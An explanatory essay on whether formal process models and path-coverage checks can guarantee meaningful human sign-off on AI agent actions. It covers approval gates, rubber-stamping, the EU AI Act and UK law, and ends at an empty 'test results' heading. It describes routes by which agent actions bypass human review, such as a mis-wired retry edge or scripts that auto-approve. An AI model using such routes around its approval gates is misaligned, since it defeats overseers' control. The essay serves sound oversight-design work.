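# Can formal process models guarantee meaningful human sign-off in agent pipelines?

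## Approval gates and process models

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to choose its next step and acts through software tools. It can query a database, send an email, merge a code change or pay a bill. An agent pipeline is a sequence of steps in which an agent prepares and carries out such actions, usually alongside steps that ordinary code performs by fixed rules. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so a company can add an approval gate, a step at which the pipeline stops until a person approves, edits or rejects a proposed action.

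Engineers can also describe the whole pipeline mathematically and prove that, for instance, no large payment goes out without an approval. Such a proof doesn't establish whether the approver examined the payment and reached a judgment about it, which much of the gate's value depends on.

Suppose a company has an agent that reads supplier invoices and drafts payments. The pipeline pays amounts of 1,000 or less immediately, but sends larger ones to a person in the accounts department and pays only after that person approves. *New human-in-the-loop capabilities add fine-grained control*, an announcement from the workflow automation company n8n, describes nearly the same arrangement, in which expense reports above $1,000 go to a manager before submission. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, would call the manager's step manual. They call a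 step automated if a bot copies invoice data by fixed rules, and autonomous if an agent senses, decides and acts by itself. An approval gate therefore puts a manual step back into a pipeline that could otherwise run without people.

### How a gate stops a pipeline

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, documents the mechanism. The LLM proposes one or more tool calls, such as a call to the payment tool with a supplier, an account number and an amount. Before any tool runs, ordinary code checks each call against a policy that lists the tools under review. If a call matches, the code halts the run and saves its state so that the run can resume when a decision arrives. A developer can also add a condition to the policy, which for the invoice pipeline would be that the amount exceeds 1,000. All other payments would then go through without review.

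The reviewer has up to four options. Approving runs the call unchanged, editing runs it with altered arguments, and rejecting cancels it and returns the reviewer's feedback to the agent. Responding is for tools whose only purpose is to ask a person a question.

Other vendors' gates follow much the same cycle. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, the surrounding application supplies a decision, and the run resumes from its saved state. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers on the company's cloud platform, allows for pauses of months or more. Its sample code for expense claims sends a reminder after four hours, escalates after 24 and times out after seven days. The code also writes each decision to an audit table with the workflow's identifier, the verdict, the decision-maker's name, the time and,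 optionally, a reason.

Reviewers often see little information about the action they are asked to approve. According to n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools*, the reviewer gets a request through a channel such as Slack, email or chat, sees which tool the agent wants to use and its parameters, and approves or denies it. Cloudflare's sample screen shows an amount, a short description, the requester's name and two buttons. Cloudflare advises developers to show exactly what the action will do, including all its arguments, but even the full arguments may not be enough to judge by. In a reply to n8n's announcement, one user said that a request to delete an email includes only the email's identifier, but the reviewer needs the subject and sender. The user wanted ordinary code to fetch those details, because an LLM writing the summary might mix something up.

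### Process models, runs and guarantees

A process model is a mathematical description of which steps can follow which, and who may perform them. In its simplest form it is a graph, with steps as nodes and arrows for the permitted order. The first two steps in the invoice model are reading the invoice and drafting the payment. From there, one arrow leads straight to payment for amounts up to 1,000, and another leads to the approval gate. At the gate, approval leads to payment, rejection closes the case unpaid, and an edit sends the altered draft back to the gate for a fresh decision.

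A run is one execution of the pipeline, recorded as a sequence of events. In the graph, it is a path from start to end, such as "read, draft, pay" or "read, draft, request approval, reject, close". Because a reviewer can edit any number of times, even this small graph permits infinitely many runs. Nobody can test them all, which is the main reason to prove something about the model instead.

*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions in a general form. They start from a finite list of basic facts, such as that a certain step has just occurred or that a document has a certain quality. An instant is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and a trace is an infinite sequence of instants (a run that finishes stays in its end state for ever). A specification defines the set of traces that the process admits. If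 M is the set that the invoice model admits and Φ is the set of all traces in which no large payment precedes an approval, then a guarantee is the statement that M ⊆ Φ, meaning that every run the model allows has the property.

The property itself needs a precise wording. De Giacomo and colleagues use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, and in that notation the payment rule reads:

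large → (¬pay W approve)

In words, if the amount is large, no payment occurs until an approval does. The W stands for "weak until", which does not require an approval ever to occur. With the ordinary "until", a run that ends in a rejection would count as a violation even though nothing went wrong.

A guarantee always rests on assumptions about the real system. The proof for the invoice model assumes that nothing outside the pipeline can call the payment tool, that the software follows the graph, and that the amount used to choose a branch matches the invoice. If the agent misreads 4,500.00 as 450.00, the payment takes the short path even though the proof is still valid. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a similar weakness in a travel expense process. A traveller marks each claim as internal or customer-facing. A manager must approve internal claims, while an expense handler only assesses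 the documentation for customer-facing ones. The process cannot verify the mark, so a self-interested traveller with good documentation does better by choosing "customer-facing", which avoids the manager's approval.

Software can also depart from the graph in less obvious ways. LangChain warns that the condition that decides whether a tool call pauses runs again when the agent resumes. If the result is different, the tool runs and the reviewer's answer has no effect, even if it was a rejection. A process model that evaluates the condition only once leaves out this case.

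### Where the methods come from

Carl Adam Petri invented Petri nets in the 1960s as a general way of modelling processes. A net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which consume tokens from some places and produce them in others. In 1998, van der Aalst adapted them to office work in *The Application of Petri Nets to Workflow Management*, calling the result workflow nets. Each task becomes a transition, each condition between tasks becomes a place, and the tokens mark how far a single case, such as one invoice, has progressed. A workflow net has one start place and one end place, and every task and condition must lie on a path from start to end.

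The standard test of such a net is soundness, which van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues define by three requirements in *Soundness of Workflow Nets* (2011). A case must be able to finish from any state it can reach. When it finishes, no tokens may remain elsewhere in the net. Every task must be reachable by some route. If the designer of the invoice pipeline forgot to draw an arrow from "reject" to the end, the model would fail the first requirement, because a rejected invoice could never finish. Mistakes like this are common. Van der Aalst and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 process models in which at least 10% had errors, and the share was 20.9% among the 604 models in a reference collection from the software company SAP.

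A soundness check catches anomalies that can be detected without knowing anything about the business, so it does not test for approvals. A pipeline that pays every invoice immediately, with no person involved, is sound. Someone who knows the business has to specify the rule that large payments need approval as a separate property, which needs its own proof. The nets that van der Aalst and colleagues study also leave out data and resources, so a modeller has to add the invoice amount and the approver through extensions.

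Few companies draw Petri nets. Most analysts who model processes use a diagram notation such as Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), which has symbols for tasks, branching points and participants. Van der Aalst and colleagues note that BPMN has no formal semantics, but that its basic constructs translate easily into Petri nets. A program can then use model checking to prove that a property holds, by exploring the states the model can reach and finding no violation. But the number of states can be infinite, and for nets that allow cancellation no algorithm can decide soundness in every case.

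Traditional process models fix the order of work in advance, so they are a poor fit for agents that choose their own next step. Process-model researchers were already discussing this problem at meetings in 2025, and in 2026 they published a series of papers on it under the name agentic business process management. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) is a manifesto for the field that grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Its central idea is the frame, a set of rules within which an agent may decide freely. An operational frame prescribes steps, whereas a normative frame sets obligations and prohibitions and lets the agent decide how to comply. In one example, agents in a purchasing process can create and pay orders only through a central IT system, which enforces a four-eyes rule requiring a second person's approval. The manifesto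 lists as open problems how to balance autonomy against control, when an agent should hand a decision back to a human, and who is liable when a framed agent causes harm.

More technical work followed the same line, including the definitions by De Giacomo and colleagues. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) turns BPMN diagrams directly into running agent pipelines. The diagram determines when each step runs, the agent determines how to perform it, and human approval remains an ordinary BPMN task. Most of the team work for Semtation, the firm that makes the modelling tool used in the paper, so their favourable view of the approach is unsurprising. *Agentproof* (2026) applies checks closely related to soundness to graphs whose nodes are labelled LLM, tool or human.

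### How often pipelines have gates

Approval gates are rare, at least in published pipelines. For *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) collected public templates from n8n, where users connect applications and LLMs in a visual editor. After removing duplicates and templates without working logic, they had 6,003 workflows with an LLM component. n8n stores each workflow as a text file listing its steps and connections, so they could rebuild each one as a graph. From each LLM step, they searched up to six steps forward for an external action, such as sending an email or writing to a database, and recorded the steps in between.

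| What lies between LLM and action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person, on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| Workflow logic such as a condition or a format check, but no person | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing: the LLM step connects directly to the action | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable LLM step | 372 | 6.20% |

Direct and logic-mediated action together make up 68.32% of the sample. Among the 4,268 workflows in which the search found a path from an LLM to an action, the share with a person on a path rises only to 3.9%. Tang and colleagues inspected 200 workflows by hand and found that their program had classified the paths correctly.

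The figure of 2.78% could be too high or too low. A step counted as human control only on strong evidence, such as the phrase "wait for approval", and not on words like "review" or "confirm" alone, so the study may have missed some gates. But a workflow needed only one path through a person to be placed in the top row. The invoice pipeline described above would count as human-gated although all its small payments bypass the gate, and so would a pipeline with a forgotten route around its only reviewer. The sample matters more than either of these problems. Public templates are often tutorials and demonstrations, and a company that lets an agent spend its money may well be more careful than someone writing a template. The study therefore shows how people design and share workflows, but it cannot show how private production systems behave.

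One template that Tang and colleagues examined closely resembles the invoice example. A user uploads an invoice through Slack, software converts the image to text, and an LLM extracts the vendor and the amounts. Ordinary code then repairs the formatting, looks for duplicates and compares the result with existing records. Only ambiguous cases go to a person, who can approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid or archive it. Tang and colleagues point out that the automatic checks catch malformed, inconsistent or duplicate output, but do not establish that the extracted amount matches the original document. That comparison is left to the reviewer, so nobody makes it for invoices that are not sent for review.

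### The approver inside the model

A standard process model does not represent that comparison. Van der Aalst states that treating a task as a transition abstracts from what happens inside it, and that application data, such as the text of an evaluation report, lies outside the process definition. He adds that a workflow system cannot force employees to carry out a task, since they may be ill, on holiday or at lunch. The system can only offer the task and record that someone has done it. In the travel expense model of De Giacomo and colleagues, the manager's goal is only to reach approval or denial eventually. They deliberately leave the choice between the two open because the manager is trusted to decide well from informal knowledge.

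An approval event need not involve a person. OpenAI writes that "a person or policy" may approve a sensitive action, and its sample code loops through all pending requests and approves each one. The approve button in Cloudflare's sample screen passes on the name "admin", whoever presses it. Developers should replace such placeholders, but a pipeline that kept them would still produce approval events in the right order.

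If a process model records only that an approval occurred, a proof about that model cannot show whether anyone reviewed the payment. Suppose an accountant spends ten minutes comparing a draft payment of 4,500 with the invoice and the purchase order before approving it. Another accountant approves the same draft from a phone without reading it (rubber-stamping), and at a third company a script approves it. All three runs have the same trace in the model, and all three satisfy the guarantee that no large payment is made before an approval.

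## What makes a sign-off meaningful

A sign-off is a recorded approval, whether or not any thought preceded it. It is meaningful if it came from someone who could stop the action, had the information needed, examined that information and reached their own view. The accountant who compared the draft payment with the invoice and the purchase order gave a meaningful sign-off, but the accountant who approved the same draft from a phone without reading it did not, and neither did the script.

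A sign-off can be meaningful even if the decision turns out to be wrong. An accountant who checks every line of an invoice but misses a well-forged account number has still given a meaningful sign-off. Most rubber-stamped payments are probably correct because most invoices are genuine, so a company can't easily detect rubber-stamping from results alone.

A company can require a person's approval and still lack meaningful sign-offs. Presence in the loop means only that the pipeline waits for somebody, as it did for the accountant with the phone. Accountability on paper means that a record names the person who must answer for the payment, and an audit table like Cloudflare's would name both accountants equally accurately. The power to stop the action is part of the definition, but a person can hold that power for years without looking at any payments.

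### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by a team of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, gives a fuller account of what a human overseer needs. It uses "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and starts from the purpose of oversight, which it takes to be reducing risk. By its definition, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

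Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the relevant part of the world. A person who can only watch lacks it, and so does a person with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or the chance to object in a workplace that ignores objections by default. If a tool runs even though the reviewer rejected the call, a fault LangChain warns about, the reject button becomes a pseudo-option. An unattractive option is still real, so someone who can halt a whole production line has causal power even if they would rarely want to do so.

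Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to make the decision. The person has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they can intervene and what would happen if they did. The n8n user who was asked to approve deleting an email had a working reject button but almost no epistemic access, because the request showed only the email's identifier.

The third condition, self-control, means that the person can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Having to act quickly does not by itself remove it. Sterz and colleagues count a worker who slams a stop button milliseconds before a robot would injure a coworker as self-controlled.

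The person must also have fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce risk while giving suitable weight to other interests. An accountant whose manager rewards clearing invoices quickly may have every document on the screen but little wish to find a problem.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Effective oversight, in their view, is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This helps to distinguish moral responsibility from formal accountability. If the gate showed the accountant only a supplier's name and an amount, the accountant was not morally responsible for missing a wrong account number, even if company rules assign the blame. Read strictly, however, the account also seems to excuse an accountant who could have opened the invoice but chose not to, since that accountant also lacked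 the knowledge. A natural reply is that this accountant had the power, knowledge and self-control needed to open the invoice, and is responsible for not doing so.

Holding reviewers accountable can also backfire. Someone who expects to justify a decision may check more carefully, but Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a bad output pass to avoid the paperwork. A gate that requires a written reason for rejections but not for approvals would create that incentive.

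Two features of the account make it hard to use in a proof. First, effectiveness comes in degrees, and "effective" ordinarily means effective enough for the context. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough, whereas a property in a process model has to be either true or false of each run. Second, the account describes a person in a role, while a sign-off is a single event. An accountant with good tools and good intentions can still approve a payment without checking it properly, so the conditions would have to hold at the moment of each approval.

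### Necessary links and overseers

A person's position in the process is a separate question from how well they judge. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two positions by their causal role. With a human in the loop, the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop stands outside a process that produces decisions by default, and can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch.

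A single setting can determine whether a human reviewer acts as a gate or a switch. An accountant is a gate if the pipeline pays only after the accountant approves, and a switch if it pays unless the accountant objects within 24 hours. These arrangements are at neighbouring levels on a widely used scale of automation, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's causal role changes in kind between them.

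Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system consciously, and placed to intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. Such an overseer is a kind of switch. A mandatory sign-off remains a gate even when it becomes routine, but a person who approves every case without judging it is not an overseer. One person can fill both roles, as the driver of a partly automated car does by setting the destination and watching the road. But Baum and Laux see a conflict in combining them, because a person who must act for the process to continue is part of that process and may lose critical distance. They suggest having a separate person review patterns across many decisions, or designing the system to reveal disagreements between the reviewer and an independent benchmark.

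Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. That is surely true, but it compares a good switch with a bad gate. In either arrangement, whether an accountant catches a wrong payment depends on how careful they are. The arrangements differ most when the accountant is ill or on holiday, because the gate holds the payment and the switch lets it through. This is a strong reason to prefer a gate for actions that nobody can undo, provided that someone also checks whether the person at the gate is actually evaluating the actions.

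Baum and Laux also ask whether the human could in principle have formed the same judgment by independent means, which bears on whether the human has "a view of their own". A judge who sees a risk score can still reason from the case file, so the score informs the judgment without constituting it. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display has no independent way to judge where they are. An accountant with access to the original invoice is in the judge's position. An accountant who gets only the agent's summary cannot notice if the agent misread the amount, so the view they reach is partly the agent's, however long they study the summary.

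### The legal tests

European law contains both ideas. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, runs as follows in substance. Paragraph 1 sets that general requirement. Paragraph 2 gives its aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under paragraph 3 the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider either builds them in or identifies them for the organisation that uses the system. Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as appropriate and proportionate:

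- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

A fifth paragraph adds a two-person rule for certain biometric identification systems.

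Sterz and colleagues match this list to their own conditions. The requirements on understanding and interpretation serve epistemic access, and those on overriding and stopping need causal power and self-control. Fitting intentions have little direct counterpart because the legal text deals with actions, not motives. They also note that paragraph 4 covers the system's output but does not mention its input. In the invoice pipeline, this omission would be serious because the accountant has to compare the payment with the document the agent read.

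Paragraph 4 requires that reviewers be "enabled", so a provider can comply by giving a reviewer the right tools and information, even if the reviewer ignores them on a given day. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds a related weakness in the clause on automation bias. Providers must enable awareness of the bias, which is hard to enforce, and the Act's focus on providers does too little to address design and working context as causes.

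Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but it allows the Commission to limit how far the article applies to some Annex I products where sectoral law already gives equal protection. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

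One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025). In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists and experiments as ways to test oversight, and warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. They give education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine as examples of high-risk uses. An agent that pays suppliers probably falls outside the category.

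Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links it to an €825 million fine on Uber. Baum and Laux argue that the wording requires only that a human be part of the decision, which a perfunctory gate could satisfy. They also mention a ruling by the EU's highest court that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so involving a person later in the process does not always take a case outside the article.

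Regulators have interpreted the article more strictly than its wording requires. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes how the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) addressed rubber-stamping while the GDPR still applied there. Reviewers needed authority to override the system and confidence that nobody would penalise them for it. If they routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions might count in law as solely automated. Routine agreement alone was not enough, since reviewers should often agree with an accurate system.

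The UK has since written the idea into law. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaces the UK version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. A solely automated decision is often lawful, but the organisation must tell the person about it, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

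The same section uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A process model could largely prove that such an opportunity exists, because an approval gate is one. Nobody could prove meaningful involvement in the same way. Parliament evidently saw the two tests as different, since it enacted both in the same section.

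Official guidance on the new wording is unfinished. The ICO consulted on a draft from 31 March to 29 May (ICO, 2026). The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes solely automated decisions as lacking real human control over the result, and says that involvement must be active and not a token gesture. Under the draft criteria, as summarised in the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, the reviewer should look at the decision while it can still change, have the power to alter it, have suitable training and take account of the relevant data. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In November, the Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance on automated decisions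 as forthcoming.

Organisations can fail the test without knowing it. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO concluded many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. Thirty conversations cannot establish how common this is across the economy, but they suggest that an organisation's belief that a human is involved is poor evidence that one is.

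### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal company documents. Software checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay for that test or procedure. The software passed mismatches to a doctor, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 claims took ten seconds.

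At the reported average of 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's doctors would have spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials. Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that the process covered low-cost tests and procedures, applied only after patients had received treatment, and existed to speed up payment. Patients filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California in July 2023, arguing among other things that their plans promised a medical director's decision. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case go forward, but the ruling addressed only whether the complaint stated a valid claim, not whether the 1.2-second figure was accurate.

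If the reports are accurate, the doctors were a necessary link, since a denial on medical grounds needed a doctor's signature. They were accountable on paper and could presumably have refused to sign. But on this account they lacked knowledge of the patients, so their signatures were rubber stamps. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, and the doctors reportedly did not try. The short time alone would not settle the matter, since Sterz and colleagues accept that people can make real decisions in a fraction of a second.

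The case is hard because doctors may have exercised judgment earlier, when somebody drew up the list of acceptable diagnoses. One could argue that, if the list was sound, there was nothing left to decide about the individual claim. Baum and Laux recognise a similar form of control, in which people set limits in advance and revise them based on results. They treat it as a different kind of control because people judge the range of permitted decisions rather than the individual decision. The UK draft guidance takes a similar position. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, it does not count designing or building a system as meaningful involvement in the system's decisions.

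That classification seems right. A list of codes may be a sensible policy for cheap, routine tests, but a company that uses one is automating those decisions and should say so. The doctor's signature suggests to patients that a doctor considered their circumstances, which a list can't do for an unusual patient. A company that lets staff approve a hundred agent payments with one click faces the same choice. The click isn't evidence that anyone examined the payments, so the company can either defend the rule that selected them or have someone examine them.

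### From approvals to judgments

A process model of Cigna's procedure would have passed its check, since no denial on medical grounds went out before a doctor signed it. To get from such a result to the claim that people want to make about oversight takes an argument with four premises:

1. Every run with a risky action contains an approval.
2. The approval covers that very action.
3. The approval comes from the right people.
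4. Whoever gives the approval has examined and judged the action.

Therefore, every risky action has been judged.

"Contains" has to mean that the approval comes before the action, as the temporal formula for the invoice pipeline requires. With that reading the argument is valid. Let R(a) be the set of people entitled to approve an action a. The first three premises together give

risky(a) ∧ executed(a) → approved(p, a) for some p in R(a)

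and the fourth adds

approved(p, a) → judged(p, a).

The conclusion follows from the two lines together. Without the second line, the most that follows is that someone entitled to approve the action recorded an approval. A process model can represent the events, roles and data in the first line, but the second line concerns what happened in a person's mind. A modeller could define "approved" to include judgment, but that would assume the conclusion, and the real system would still record only a click.

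The premise about judgment has several parts, and software can come closer to guaranteeing some than others. The table separates them using the conditions of Sterz and colleagues.

| Condition | A model can prove | A system can enforce or record | Both presuppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approval precedes every risky action | The order of events in every run the model allows | That the tool stays blocked until an approval arrives | That no route to the tool lies outside the pipeline |
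| The approval covers that action | That no step changes the action after approval | The exact details approved and carried out | That the screen shows the reviewer those details correctly |
| The right people approve | That the approver has the required role and did not prepare the action | Logins, roles and names | That each person uses only their own account |
| Causal power | That a rejection never leads to the action | Cancellation of rejected calls | That the reviewer can reject without fear of penalty |
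| Epistemic access | That a step which fetches the documents precedes the request | Which documents the reviewer opened | That the documents suffice and the reviewer understands them |
| Self-control and examination | Only the order of recorded steps, such as "open file" before "approve" | Time spent, workload and hours on shift | That the reviewer paid attention |
| Fitting intentions and an independent view | Nothing about the view itself | A written reason, or a judgment recorded before the agent's answer appears | That the reviewer wanted to find errors and did not simply adopt the agent's view |

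The records in the lower rows are evidence of judgment, and some may be good evidence. An accountant who opened the invoice and wrote that its total differed from the purchase order almost certainly looked at both. But a reviewer can leave a file open during a phone call, or paste "checked, fine" into the box meant for reasons. Such records are still worth keeping under the 2019 ICO guidance, because an organisation needs a way to demonstrate genuine assessment.

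The premise about judgment can also hold for only some approvals. If reviewers examine 60 of every 100 risky payments they approve, they sign off on the other 40 without examining them.

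## Coverage: proving that no action avoids the gate

Formal methods handle the first premise best, namely that every run with a risky action contains an approval. A pipeline has coverage if every path to a risky action passes through an approval gate, and software can check this before the pipeline goes into service. The usual obstacle is effort, because general model checkers such as SPIN require someone to rewrite the pipeline in a special modelling language. This took about 60 lines for one email pipeline with eight nodes. *Agentproof* avoids the rewriting by reading the objects developers have already built in LangGraph (LangChain's library for building agents as graphs), CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit, and converting them into one common kind of graph.

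### A graph with typed nodes

Formally, the graph is a tuple

G = (V, E, κ, λ, T, v₀, X)

V is a finite set of nodes and E is the set of directed edges between them. The function κ labels each node as entry, exit, tool, LLM, router, human, subgraph or passthrough. A human node is any node that κ labels "human". The function λ labels each edge as direct, conditional, parallel or loop. T lists the tools that each tool node can call, v₀ is the single entry node, and X is the set of exits. The graph contains no invoice amounts, text or names of people.

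The missing amounts cause a difficulty for the invoice pipeline. *Agentproof* identifies risky actions by the name of the tool, and a single tool called "pay" would make both the small payments, which need no approval, and the large ones, which do. A modeller can split it into "pay-small", which refuses amounts above 1,000, and "pay-large". Suppose the pipeline then has these edges:

| From | To | When |
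|---|---|---|
| start | read | always |
| read | draft | always |
| draft | amount check | normally |
| amount check | pay-small | up to 1,000 |
| amount check | review | above 1,000 |
| review | pay-large | approved |
| review | end | rejected |
| review | review | edited |
| pay-small | end | always |
| pay-large | end | the bank accepts the payment |
| pay-large | retry | the bank's service times out |
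| retry | pay-large | always |
| draft | retry | the supplier database times out |

The last edge is a mistake. A developer wrote the retry step for the bank and later reused it for the supplier database, which the drafting step uses to confirm the account number. When that database times out, the retry step sends the bank a payment that nobody has reviewed. Each edge looks harmless by itself, and a test run would miss the fault unless the database timed out during it.

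### Searching for a path around the gate

*Agentproof* defines two checks for human approval. The basic one asks whether the graph contains any human node:

HumanGate(G) ⇔ there is a v in V with κ(v) = human

The faulty invoice pipeline passes, because it has a review step. An optional check, HumanGateCov(G, S), takes a set S of sensitive tools and requires every path from v₀ to a node that calls one of them to pass through a human node. Only this second check tests coverage. It works in three steps:

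1. Delete every human node, along with the edges into and out of it.
2. Search outwards from the entry node and mark every node that the remaining edges can reach.
3. Report any marked node that calls a tool in S, with the path that led there.

In the invoice graph, S contains pay-large and the first step deletes the review. The search reaches read and draft, then the amount check and retry, then pay-small and pay-large. Because it reaches pay-large, the coverage check fails and returns the path start → read → draft → retry → pay-large. If the developer removes the edge from draft to retry, the search still reaches pay-small and the end but not pay-large, so the coverage check passes.

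This works because a path that avoids every human node is still there after the deletion, so the search will find it. If the search can't reach pay-large, every path to pay-large in the original graph goes through a human node. The result holds for all of the infinitely many runs, although the search visits each node only once. Its running time is proportional to the number of nodes and edges.

A pass guarantees only that some human node comes earlier on the path. Suppose a clerk supplies missing invoice numbers between the reading and drafting steps. The clerk's step is also a human node, so the pipeline could send every draft straight to the bank and still pass. A pipeline whose "rejected" edge leads to pay-large by mistake could also pass, because the path goes through the review whatever the reviewer decides. A more careful modeller would add a separate node that the run enters only after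 a reviewer approves the payment, and delete only that node before searching.

### Approval before, or approval after

Some rules depend on the order and number of events. For example, the invoice pipeline calls pay-large again after a bank time-out, and a company might want a fresh approval before the second call. The deletion check can't express this rule because the first approval is already on the path. *Agentproof* uses finite automata for such rules.

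A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads events one at a time. A table gives the next state for each combination of current state and event. Three states (locked, unlocked and violated) are enough to express the rule that no large payment may precede an approval. The automaton starts locked, and an approval unlocks it. A large payment while it is locked moves it to the violated state, where it stays. To require a fresh approval for each payment, the modeller makes a payment in the unlocked state lock the automaton again.

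To check every run at once, a program searches the graph and the automaton together. It explores pairs (v, q), where v is a node and q is the automaton's state after the event at that node. Starting from (start, locked), the program follows each edge and updates the state. The path through the review leads to (pay-large, unlocked), but the faulty path leads to (pay-large, violated), which the program reports. This search, known as a product construction, keeps the two histories apart, whereas an ordinary search would mark pay-large as visited only once, regardless of the path taken. The number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of states, here 9 × 3 = 27, so the search always finishes.

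The method is only as good as the rule that someone gives it. One of the example policies in *Agentproof* bears the name "Deploy approval" and concerns putting new software into service:

tool:deploy -> F tool:approve

F stands for "eventually", so the rule requires an approval after the deployment. An approver who first sees a change when it is already live may be able to undo it, but can't prevent it. Logicians have long distinguished the two orders. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, part of a catalogue of common temporal properties, gives formulas that come to the following here, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually":

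Precedence: ¬deploy W approve

Response: □(deploy → ◇approve)

The first has the same form as the invoice pipeline's payment rule. The catalogue's entry *Precedence Property Pattern* states that precedence and response are not equivalent, and that precedence does not require a separate enabling event for each later event. One approval can therefore satisfy the rule for any number of later deployments.

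The automaton for the printed rule is even weaker. Part of a run can never show that "an approval will eventually follow" is false, because the approval may still come. *Agentproof* therefore requires the approval to come before the next deployment. According to its appendix, a deployment moves the automaton from an idle state to a waiting state, an approval moves it back, and a second deployment while it is waiting counts as a violation. Ending the run in the waiting state does not. The table compares the three rules on short complete runs.

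| Run | Precedence | Response | Printed rule's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve, deploy | satisfied | violated | no violation |
| deploy, approve | violated | satisfied | no violation |
| deploy | violated | violated | no violation |
| approve, deploy, deploy | satisfied | violated | violation |
| deploy, deploy | violated | violated | violation |

A pipeline that builds software, deploys it once and stops would therefore pass the "Deploy approval" rule even though its graph contains no approval.

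The tool's policy language can't express the correct rule, "no deployment until approval", because it has no operator for the past and its "until" form accepts an event on the left but not the absence of one. When monitoring live runs, a developer can work around this by tagging every event except deployments as harmless and requiring "harmless until approve". All 15 policies in the evaluation fit the language, but the same team wrote the policies and the language, and the paper concedes that requirements outside the grammar were unlikely to come up. Approval before deployment seems to be one of those requirements. The coverage check gets the order right because it looks for a human node on the way to the tool, so a developer can put the deployment tool in S and ignore the temporal rule.

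Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use a logic that can refer to the past, and state the requirement directly:

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ⧫approved(a))

The filled diamond means "at some earlier time". For every action a, if a is destructive, then an approval of a has already occurred.

### The test results

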